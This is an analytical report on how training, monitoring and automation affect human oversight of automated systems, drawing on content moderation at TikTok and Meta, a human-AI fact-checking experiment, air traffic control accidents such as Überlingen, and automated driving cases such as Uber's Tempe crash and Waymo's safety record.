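According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, and had 3,738 moderators there. For the previous half-year, the same source says, TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions were correct. If that rate still held, about 2.3 million of the automated removals in the first half of 2026 were mistakes.

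Appeals correct some wrongful removals, but only when users file them. TikTok reinstated 8.4 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.8% of the number it removed. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that outside dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. Users choose which cases to bring, so this doesn't mean that half of all decisions are wrong. Nor does a low number of appeals show that decisions are accurate if appealing is difficult. The European Commission has made a preliminary finding that Meta's procedure for challenging decisions breaks EU law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

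Moderation errors can look rare when they are measured as a share of all content instead of a share of removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. But Meta removes less than 1% of content, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. If both figures were close to these limits, about one removal in ten would be a mistake. Errors can also rise suddenly, as when a software bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

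### What a small review share does to training

Suppose automated decisions are wrong on 0.1% of TikTok's 35 billion uploads, which makes 35 million errors, counting both violations left up and harmless videos removed. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 moderators could check about 1.5% of the videos in a quarter. With partial review, raising the catch rate by g prevents as many errors as cutting the system's error rate by a relative share r when

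r = vg / (1 − vc).

This holds for random checks. If software sorts the queue well, moderators see a larger share of the errors, and that share replaces v in the formula. The table shows the effect of raising the moderators' catch rate from 60% to 75%. All the figures except the number of uploads are invented.

| How the company chooses videos | Share of errors moderators see | Extra errors corrected | System improvement with the same effect |
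|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.5% | 79,000 | 0.2% fewer errors |
| With a well-sorted queue | 40% | 2,100,000 | 7.9% fewer errors |

The same reviewer training is about 27 times as valuable when reviewers work from a sorted queue as when they check content at random. The queue still misses violations that the AI confidently judges harmless, unless users report them.

A reviewer's decision can matter even more when software applies it to copies of the same post. If a reviewer removes a post and the software then removes 50 copies, that one decision has taken down 51 posts, whether or not they broke the rules. Training is therefore worth most for reviewers whose decisions the software applies to other posts.

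Training can also slow people down. If moderators become more careful and take 36 seconds per video instead of 30, they check 17% fewer videos. Under random review, their catch rate must then rise from 60% to 72% to correct the same number of errors. The loss is smaller with a sorted queue, because the videos they no longer reach are the least urgent.

### Which decisions to leave to people

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested a way of dividing decisions between people and AI, using fact-checking as the example. In July 2024, each of 1,501 online participants judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

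Participants also saw a calibrated probability that the statement was true, based on the output of OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access. For each probability x, the researchers measured V(x), the share of statements that people judged correctly when shown x. The AI alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | People who see the probability are right |
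|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. The resulting rule lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and sends the rest to people. An organisation can use this method without knowing why people misuse advice or when they stop making an effort, because V(x) already includes the effects of both.

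The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the organisation picked their cases. This assumption could fail if people behave differently when they know they are getting only doubtful cases, a possible problem with dividing X-rays between radiologists and AI. The researchers therefore tested five arrangements with about 2,000 new participants. The table also includes the AI working alone. Times are averaged over all statements, including those the AI decided.

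| Who decides | What people see from the AI | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Nothing | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything | Exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything | One of three probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | – | 73.3% | None |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Nothing | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
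| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Exact probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

All five results were within 1.6 percentage points of what the curve had predicted, including those where people received only doubtful cases. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its predictions for the rest added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. It also took a quarter more human time, partly because people decided slightly more cases. A prediction near 50% contains little information, so we would expect seeing one to help little.

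People did worse than the AI on confident cases mainly because they overrated their own information. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points when people decide every case, while correcting their underuse of the AI's prediction would add only 0.1. Radiologists, by contrast, mostly gave the AI too little weight. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better but distrust outside advice.

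The experiment didn't test training, but it does indicate how much training people to use AI advice could achieve. The best statistical combination of each person's answer and the AI's prediction was 75.3% accurate. This was about two points better than people did when they decided every case with the AI's help, but only 0.4 points better than dividing the cases. Interviewed in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring recommends training people to reason about probabilities and building AI that focuses on information people don't already have.

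Training people to check facts better could add more. They decided about 45% of the statements under the rule, so raising their accuracy on those by five points would raise overall accuracy by about 2.3 points. The gain would be smaller with a better AI. The August 2026 version of the paper repeats the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right on 86.4% of statements when it could search the web. People would then decide only 13.9% of cases, and the same improvement would add 0.7 points. Dividing the cases between people and the AI would give 86.7% accuracy, almost the same as using the AI alone, while letting people decide everything with its help would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

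Some of the AI's remaining errors reflect problems with the database used to score it. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. Moderators face more of this ambiguity, because whether a post counts as harassment depends on how someone reads the rule.

### What training can change

Training matters in audits even though auditors see very few posts. After Meta improved its reviewer training and review procedures, its estimate of how common nudity and sexual activity were on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the rise to changes in how reviewers labelled the samples. If the new labels are right, reviewers had been missing about a third of these violations. Meta changed training and procedures together, so their separate effects are unknown.

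In the same period, changes to Facebook's detection software reduced the prevalence of violent and graphic content from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%, a fall of about a fifth. Better reviewing helped Meta see how many violations it was missing. Meta now plans to use AI to help measure prevalence. If that AI has the same blind spots as the moderation software, the audits will miss the same violations.

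Clear rules are easier to teach than disputed ones. Facebook gives some reviewers a tool that highlights slurs, and pop-up notes that explain what certain words mean, so they have less to remember. But the rules change, and each change makes some earlier training out of date. In January 2025, Meta announced steps to allow more speech, and in March 2026 it said it would change how it treats content about QAnon and Antifa. Training can make reviewers agree with one another, but it doesn't settle whether the company has interpreted a rule correctly, which is often what users dispute.

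Training moderators in a platform's rules does not teach them new languages. Kroet (2024) reports in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* that TikTok had six moderators for Estonian, eight for Croatian and none for Maltese or Irish in 2024. Six people each working 40 hours a week means an average of 1.4 on duty at any time, so hiring a seventh Estonian moderator may help more than training the six.

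AI could fill some of these gaps. Meta (2026) reports that its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online; it previously covered about 80 languages. Outsiders can't easily check how well such systems work in each language. *Trading nuance for scale?* analyses 439 million moderation decisions from eight large platforms and finds that most were automated and applied uniformly across Europe. The EU database that holds these decisions has no language-specific data.

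Much of the work is also distressing. In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), Lynda Ouazar, who worked at TikTok for three years, says that moderators see child sexual exploitation, rape, terrorism and self-harm. Training may prepare moderators for such material, but automation can spare them from watching some of it, a benefit that the escape rate doesn't measure.

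When moderators leave, their employer loses what it spent on training them. Suppose a course takes 160 hours and a moderator works 1,800 hours a year. The course takes up 18% of a moderator's working time if they leave after six months, 9% if they stay a year and 3% if they stay three years. Doubling the average stay saves as much per hour worked as halving the length of the course, and it also keeps experienced people in the job. Layoffs also waste training. TikTok's EU moderation staff fell by 41% between its October 2024 and August 2026 reports, from 6,354 to 3,738. A company that expects to replace its moderators within a year has little reason to pay for training that takes longer than that to pay off.

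### Replacing moderators with AI

In March 2026, Meta said it would rely less on outside moderation companies as its AI proved better than its existing methods. It argued that AI suits repetitive reviews of graphic content, and areas such as scams and drug sales where offenders keep changing tactics. In early tests, its AI found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

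In these tests, the AI system did better than existing teams on both misses and wrongful removals. However, the announcement gives no sample sizes, and the tests did not include teams that had received more training or time.

AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The Financial Times reported that Meta wanted to raise this above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

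TikTok announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. A year later, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) described layoffs at the two companies affecting hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain. The companies were also moving some of the work elsewhere, so AI wasn't replacing all of those jobs.

TikTok removed 188 million videos worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, up from 175 million two quarters earlier. Automated detection accounted for more than 97% of those removals, up from 87%. These figures are consistent with the view that AI can take over much of the work, but they don't show how many violations remain. Ouazar argues that human moderators protect the public from what the algorithms miss.

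Critics also worry about countries where online abuse has led to violence. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* cites the example of X (formerly Twitter), where Elon Musk cut much of the safety staff after buying the company in 2022. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that use of derogatory terms for gay men rose by 58% and for transgender people by 62%. But X also reinstated suspended accounts and changed its approach to moderation, so the staff cuts may explain only part of the rise. In June 2026, OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* classed Meta's plan as a hazard rather than an incident because the reports described no actual harm. Meta was then only about halfway through the change.

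Meta intends to keep people involved in the highest-stakes decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. There are far fewer of these than posts. If a trained person reviews every one, each additional error they catch could restore someone's account or prevent a false report to the police.

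## Air traffic control: long training, selection and warning systems

Unlike content moderators, who see only a small share of what users post, air traffic controllers handle every flight in their airspace. They watch where each aircraft is heading, work out which ones will come too close to each other, and tell pilots by radio to turn, climb, descend or slow down. *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts more than 80,000 flights a day and about 13,000 controllers. That is roughly six daily flights per controller, though several controllers handle each flight.

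Two kinds of automation back up controllers. On the ground, conflict-alert software projects each aircraft's recent track forward and warns the controller if two aircraft will soon be closer than the rules allow. In the cockpit, a collision-avoidance system called TCAS exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. It first warns the crew of traffic and, if the danger grows, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, without involving the controller.

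Most of this is conventional software that follows fixed rules, so the case is evidence about people working with automation in general. Controllers also do the main job themselves and use the alerts as a backup, whereas most overseers in the other cases check a machine's output.

### How well a test predicts success

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, gives inexperienced applicants a test of memory, spatial ability, planning and decision-making. It generally makes offers to those who score at least 85 out of 100. After medical and security checks, they spend four to six months at an academy in Oklahoma City, then train on live traffic beside an experienced controller.

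GAO followed people who applied between 2017 and 2022 and counted how many of those who started at the academy had certified or were still training by 2024.

| Test score | Started at the academy | Certified or still training | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–79.9 | 46 | 18 | 39% |
| 80–84.9 | 307 | 137 | 45% |
| 85–89.9 | 1,305 | 734 | 56% |
| 90–94.9 | 1,159 | 653 | 56% |
| 95–99.9 | 621 | 381 | 61% |
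| 100 | 522 | 332 | 64% |

The test separates stronger candidates from weaker ones, but it is mostly useful for excluding low scorers. If the FAA had raised its cutoff from 85 to 95, the success rate among students who met it would have risen only from 58% to 62%, and the academy would have lost more than two-thirds of the students who met the lower cutoff. GAO calls its figures illustrative because some records were missing, and some people still in training will fail.

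Finishing the course also doesn't show that someone can control traffic safely. According to the National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), the FAA validated the test against supervisors' ratings of 1,380 controllers and the exam results of 620 academy students. As of 2023, it had not checked whether people who passed went on to succeed in the field. A revised test was due in 2026.

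### What it takes to produce a controller

The National Academies found that the academy failure rate rose from 7% in 2010 to 41% in 2017, then fell to 26% in 2024. Between 2010 and 2019, another 4–11% of hires failed in on-the-job training. The share who certified fell from 81% to 61% over the same period, with 7% of the 2019 group still in training. Nobody has established why, and the National Academies support an effort to find out. People who had already worked as controllers, mostly in the military, had a much higher success rate of 81%.

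Successful trainees take an average of 2.6 years from the start of training to their first certification. At the centres that handle high-altitude traffic, the average rose from 3.1 years in 2010 to 4.3 in 2019. The FAA's budget request for 2,300 trainees includes $95.4 million for hiring, according to AVweb's *FAA Budget Request Seeks 2,300 Controller Trainees*. That is about $41,000 per trainee, or $73,000 per successful trainee if 57% certify. Wages and instructors' time over several years probably cost far more.

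Some other ways of getting more controllers look cheaper, such as reducing dropouts from the academy. The FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026–2028* projects 743 dropouts in 2026, more than three times the 215 expected retirements. Cutting dropouts by a quarter would keep about 186 trainees, almost as many people as are expected to retire.

The FAA also paid about $12.3 million in bonuses, or about $31,000 each, to nearly 400 controllers and supervisors who could have retired, so that they would stay. But only 24% of controllers retire in their first year of eligibility. If only that share would have left without the bonus, the FAA paid about $128,000 for each person who stayed because of it.

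Scheduling may offer a larger gain. Controllers spend an average of four hours of each eight-hour shift directing traffic, and managers still draw up the rosters by hand. The FAA calculates that it would meet its staffing target if scheduling software raised the average to five hours. The software would make more use of controllers who are already trained. But the extra hour could tire them, and overtime, which cost $259 million in 2025, already causes fatigue.

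### False alerts and missed conflicts

Controllers get many alerts they don't need. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at high-altitude centres and 44% at facilities handling arrivals and departures were nuisances. They based the estimate on how long alerts lasted and how often and when controllers responded. A nuisance alert can concern a real conflict that the controller is already handling.

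Controllers might start ignoring alerts, including true ones, if many are false. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for this "cry wolf" effect in records of live traffic. They used radar tracks around 497 alerts to judge whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long that took, and whether the aircraft came closer together than the rules allow.

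In one study of air traffic control, 47% of conflict alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and those facilities did not have more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded, so they weren't relying on it to find conflicts. This is reassuring evidence from real work, though the facilities may have differed in other ways.

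The American result also comes from a system whose alerts were right about half the time. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes a system in West Africa where experts judged 313 of 315 alerts over 11 months to be false. An alert from that system is almost no evidence of a conflict, and the American result gives little reason to think controllers would keep responding to it. Baggage screeners overrode many correct alarms when most alarms were false, but they had only seconds to judge an unfamiliar image, while a controller has usually been following both aircraft for minutes.

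Aids that miss conflicts seem to do more damage. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers simulated traffic and an aid that pointed out aircraft on course to conflict. The aid helped while it was reliable, but when it missed a conflict, controllers were less likely to notice the conflict than when working without the aid. Radiologists were likewise less likely to notice cancers that software had left unmarked.

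A rough calculation shows how this affects the choice of investment. Let h be the share of conflicts that controllers notice unaided, m the share of the rest for which an alert sounds in time, and r the share of those alerts that controllers act on. The share of conflicts that nobody resolves is

(1 − h)(1 − mr).

With invented values of 99%, 90% and 95%, that is 0.145%. Training that halved the number of conflicts controllers miss would halve this figure. Software that halved the number of missing alerts, raising m from 90% to 95%, would cut it by about a third. But if controllers then relaxed a little and noticed 98.5% of conflicts instead of 99%, the gain from the software would disappear.

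### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided over the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the sequence of events in its 2004 report.

| Time before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
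| About 2 minutes | Controllers in Karlsruhe get a conflict alert and try to phone Zurich, but can't get through |
| 50 seconds | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 seconds | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 seconds | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 32 seconds | An alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody there notices it |

The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The Tupolev's crew had made a wrongful override.

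More training in spotting conflicts would probably not have helped the controller much. The controller was covering two workstations alone and guiding a late arrival at another airport while a colleague rested. Management had tolerated this arrangement at night for years. A second controller at the desk would have had a good chance of seeing the conflict in time, as the controllers in Karlsruhe did.

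Equipment mattered too. Maintenance had shut down the visual version of Zurich's conflict alert and the main telephone system, and the backup phone line didn't work, so Karlsruhe couldn't pass on its warning. Later versions of TCAS are better at reversing an instruction when the other aircraft doesn't comply.

Pilot training could have prevented the collision even with those failures, because the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. But the BFU found that the rules and manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory about what to do when TCAS and a controller gave conflicting instructions. Regulators had to decide which instruction took priority before anyone could train pilots to follow it. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS, a change that cost little and applies to every crew.

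### Washington, 2025

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter hit a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for a year and approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

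AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026) reports that the probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path. Controllers there relied heavily on visual separation, which makes a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft responsible for avoiding it. The helicopter crew said they could see the jet, but they were looking at a different aircraft.

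The warning system worked, but too late to prevent the collision. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, a conflict alert was sounding in the tower about 20 seconds before impact. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. The crew may have missed part of that message because they were transmitting at the same moment. The cockpit collision-avoidance system, TCAS, offered little protection because it does not issue climb or descend instructions so close to the ground.

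Staffing is harder to judge here than at Überlingen. The broadcaster KTVZ reports that the NTSB considered the tower adequately staffed and said staffing levels alone did not cause the crash. But the tower had combined the positions for helicopters and local traffic, and a controller told investigators of feeling "overwhelmed". Splitting the positions again would not have required hiring anyone, and it might have given that controller time to issue an earlier and firmer instruction.

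Training could have helped with some of the other causes of the collision. The helicopter was flying above the maximum altitude for its route, and FLYING's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision* lists errors in Black Hawk altimeters among the factors. Crews who knew about these errors could have left a larger margin. Training would have been less likely to stop them from mistaking one set of lights for another at night. According to FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, the equipment at the top of the NTSB's recommendations is ADS-B In, a receiver that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. It addresses the mistake about the lights directly.

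Moving the helicopter route would have done more than any of these, because it would have removed the conflict instead of giving people a better chance of catching it. The FAA had reason to act earlier because, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the weaknesses were visible in safety data long before the accident.

### How the United States is spending its money

Congress appropriated $12.5 billion in July 2025 for a new air traffic control system. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) reports that most of the money pays for a first phase covering communications, surveillance, weather and training systems. By May 2026, the FAA had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 old copper connections with fibre.

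In November 2026, a ground stop halted flights nationwide for hours. Investigators were looking at a faulty router that seems to have overwhelmed communications between pilots and controllers, a failure that training controllers would not prevent. Days later, the administration asked Congress for another $50.1 billion. *Trump Admin Officially Requests $50B for Air Traffic System* (Rainey, 2026) reports that $10.1 billion would go to digital systems, including the tools controllers use to keep aircraft apart, and $40 billion to airport infrastructure, terminals, control centres and towers. None of the request's five items is for hiring or training controllers.

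That is far more than the $95.4 million for hiring, but the two amounts aren't directly comparable because buildings last for decades, hiring is an annual cost, and the FAA pays its controllers from a different budget. More money for hiring wouldn't produce many more controllers quickly. The FAA calls training capacity the main constraint on growth, and the National Academies trace this mostly to a shortage of retired controllers willing to teach.

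Simulators can ease the shortage. The FAA reports that its tower simulators shorten training by 27%, and it plans to install them for 117 facilities. If that reduction applies to the roughly two years it takes to certify at a smaller facility, each trainee would qualify about six and a half months sooner. Equipment spending on simulators may therefore do more for training than a larger hiring budget would.

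Auditors doubt that the rest of the equipment money will deliver what the FAA promises. GAO found no reliable estimate of the new system's lifetime cost. It also found that nobody had combined the 11,389 project schedules, so crews could arrive at the same site without a plan to limit disruption to controllers. GAO puts the first phase's cost at $10.6 billion and the remaining shortfall at $574 million (Shepardson, 2026, *US lacks funding to complete first phase of air traffic control reforms*). The previous modernisation programme, NextGen, cost $36 billion and achieved 16% of its goals, according to NewsNation's *FAA has achieved 16% of air traffic upgrade goals*.

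GAO also criticised the FAA's spending on people. The agency set a numerical goal for hiring controllers, but none for how many trainees dropped out or how long certification took. It kept records of applications, employment and on-the-job training in three databases with no common identifier, so it couldn't compare test scores with later success until GAO's staff merged the records. Without reliable data on what equipment costs or what training achieves, the FAA can't calculate the marginal return on either.

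Even the size of the shortage depends on the staffing model. In 2026, the FAA lowered its staffing target from 14,633 controllers to 12,563, according to AVweb's *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target*. The controllers' union said it had no part in the new plan. Much of the change comes from assuming that each controller is available for more of the year, which reduces the calculated shortage without adding controllers.

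### How far the case carries over

Controllers have advantages that most people who oversee AI lack. They direct traffic on every shift, so they keep the skills that Bainbridge expected operators to lose once a machine did the work. They rehearse emergencies in simulators. They must also certify on each position before working it alone, and 43% of those who start at the academy don't complete training.

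These differences matter most for the finding on false alerts. Wickens and colleagues studied people who had usually seen the conflict already and could check an alert against their own picture of the traffic. A reviewer who looks only at what the software flags has no such picture and may well start dismissing flags when half of them are wrong. Metzger and Parasuraman's result probably applies more readily to such reviewers. If experienced controllers overlook what their aid misses, a reviewer with a week's training is unlikely to do better.

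Air traffic controllers' training takes up about a tenth of a 25-year career, roughly the same share as a four-week course for a moderator who leaves after a year, so its length is less of an obstacle than it seems. Employers of AI overseers can't copy it unless people stay in the job. They could copy the certification more cheaply by testing each reviewer on known errors for each type of case before letting them work alone.

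## Automated driving: when the supervising driver was removed

Air traffic controllers stay practised because they direct traffic themselves, but a driver who supervises an automated car has little to do for most of the trip, then may have only a second or two to notice and correct a mistake. Automated driving is the strongest case for spending on the AI system, because Waymo built cars that need no supervising driver, and they now have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

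Engineers grade driving automation by how much a person still has to do, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). With a Level 2 system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, the driver must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. A Level 4 car, such as Waymo's robotaxi, drives itself without human supervision under certain conditions. Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may prompt a person to take over, are very rare.

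A driver who looks away from the road a third of the time can catch at most about two-thirds of the errors that need an immediate response. If nobody is in the driver's seat, all of those errors go uncaught. Removing this driver therefore makes the car safer only if the new system makes less than a third as many of these errors as the old one. If the driver was more attentive, the new system would have to make even fewer.

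### Google's test with its own staff

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. The project's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes a test, begun in autumn 2012, in which Google employees from outside the project used automated Lexus cars for the freeway part of their commutes. They promised in writing to pay attention all the time and knew that cameras were filming them. According to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, Google also warned that it would take the car away from anyone who broke the rules.

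The volunteers found their commutes less tiring, but they soon stopped paying proper attention. One turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone with. Waymo's then chief executive, John Krafcik, later said that the tests took place in 2013 and that an employee had fallen asleep at the wheel, as Matousek reports in *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system*.

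An alarm can wake a driver, but the driver still has to work out what is happening. Waymo cites one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take over. At 65 mph, a car travels about 500 feet in five seconds and 1,600 feet in 17.

The company considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but decided that this was probably as hard as building a car that could drive itself. It also wanted to serve people who can't drive. Its account doesn't include the number of lapses, and the volunteers were commuters, not professional test drivers, so the test is weak evidence about what serious training could achieve. But it shows that a promise, a camera and the threat of losing the car were not enough to prevent lapses.

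### The Tempe crash

Uber used trained employees to supervise its test cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software and the operator did.

| Time before impact | What happened |
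|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards a phone that is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detects the pedestrian but labels her a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | The label keeps changing, and the software discards her earlier positions each time |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognises an imminent collision but holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
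| 0.2 seconds | The software sounds an alert and begins to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator starts to steer |

Uber's engineers had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. They made it delay hard braking to prevent sudden stops from false alarms, and it would not brake hard at all if hard braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its standard emergency braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three.

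Lack of training doesn't explain the operator's failure. Uber's three-week course included practice with motorised dummies that imitated pedestrians, including jaywalkers. The operator had completed this route 73 times in automated mode and earned a performance award. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system signalled that it was switching off, and she took control within three seconds. But she spent 34% of the driving time looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

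Uber had also weakened its supervision of operators. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then introduced a tablet that made recording easier, and it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. Over about ten months, reviews did identify 18 operators who had broken the phone rules, of whom Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine.

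More frequent reviews would have taken little staff time. Watching five minutes of video a week for each of Uber's 254 operators in Tempe would have taken about 21 hours, roughly half of one full-time job. This operator looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, so even a short clip from that period would have revealed the problem.

### How test-driver programmes changed

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It also trained staff to manage fatigue and required at least 30 hours of instruction and yearly recertification.

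Uber improved the car as well. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and it changed its own software to account for jaywalkers, store their earlier positions and brake even when braking could only reduce the force of an impact. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the car with the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian.

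The NTSB judged that the second operator and the live monitoring began to address the failures in oversight. Uber's new test record offered little evidence of their effect, because Uber had changed the software and the supervision together and was driving a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph before the crash.

Google's early record is more encouraging about test drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites a 2017 study that found Google's cars had a crash rate 64% lower than human drivers. Test drivers supervised nearly all of that driving. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) dates the first driverless ride on public roads to 2015, and its *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) reports that the company reached a million driverless miles only in January 2023. The 64% figure describes the cars and their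 drivers together, so it can't show how many crashes the drivers prevented. But it shows that a company can test unfinished software with supervising drivers without making the roads more dangerous.

### Cars that still need a driver

Carmakers can't choose their customers or give them a three-week course, so they rely on monitoring. In a test of Tesla's Autopilot, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove more than 12,000 miles over a month and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, according to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024). IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* explains that Autopilot at the time monitored attention only through a sensor in the steering wheel.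 Drivers therefore learned from the warnings to move the wheel, which they could do without watching the road.

In a second study, 29 volunteers were distracted 30% of the time they used Volvo's Pilot Assist. Uber's operator spent a similar share of her trip looking down, despite her training and the camera in front of her. The two figures measure different things and she was only one person, but the comparison suggests that training does little to keep drivers attentive if nobody checks on them.

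Better driver monitoring could help as much as a better system in these cars. Suppose a driver looks away 30% of the time and catches every error while watching the road. Monitoring that halves the time spent looking away would also halve the errors the driver misses, just as halving the system's error rate would. Newer systems don't necessarily monitor drivers this well. The NTSB (2026) investigated two crashes in which drivers using Ford's BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, killing three people. Neither driver tried to brake, although one was impaired by alcohol. Shepardson reports that the agency concluded Ford's monitoring is ineffective against distraction. Ford also let drivers using BlueCruise turn off automatic emergency braking, the same protection Uber had disabled.

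Changing how the car shares control might help keep drivers engaged. Some systems switch off when the driver steers, while others allow small corrections. Drivers with the second kind were 40–48% less likely to say they would take their hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. This was a survey, so it doesn't show that they drove more attentively. Insurance data also haven't established that partial automation prevents crashes, although the cars in the analysis described in *IIHS Study Says Partial Automation May Not Prevent Crashes* were five to eleven years old.

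### Waymo's record without a driver

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company publishes the cars' crash rates, which include crashes that other road users caused.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
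| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death. It had about three.

The human benchmark uses police crash records and mileage data from the same cities, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the areas where its cars drive most. For the "any reported injury" row, it also assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human benchmark.

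In an independent check, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS read companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and about the same as the human rate in Austin, where the sample was small.

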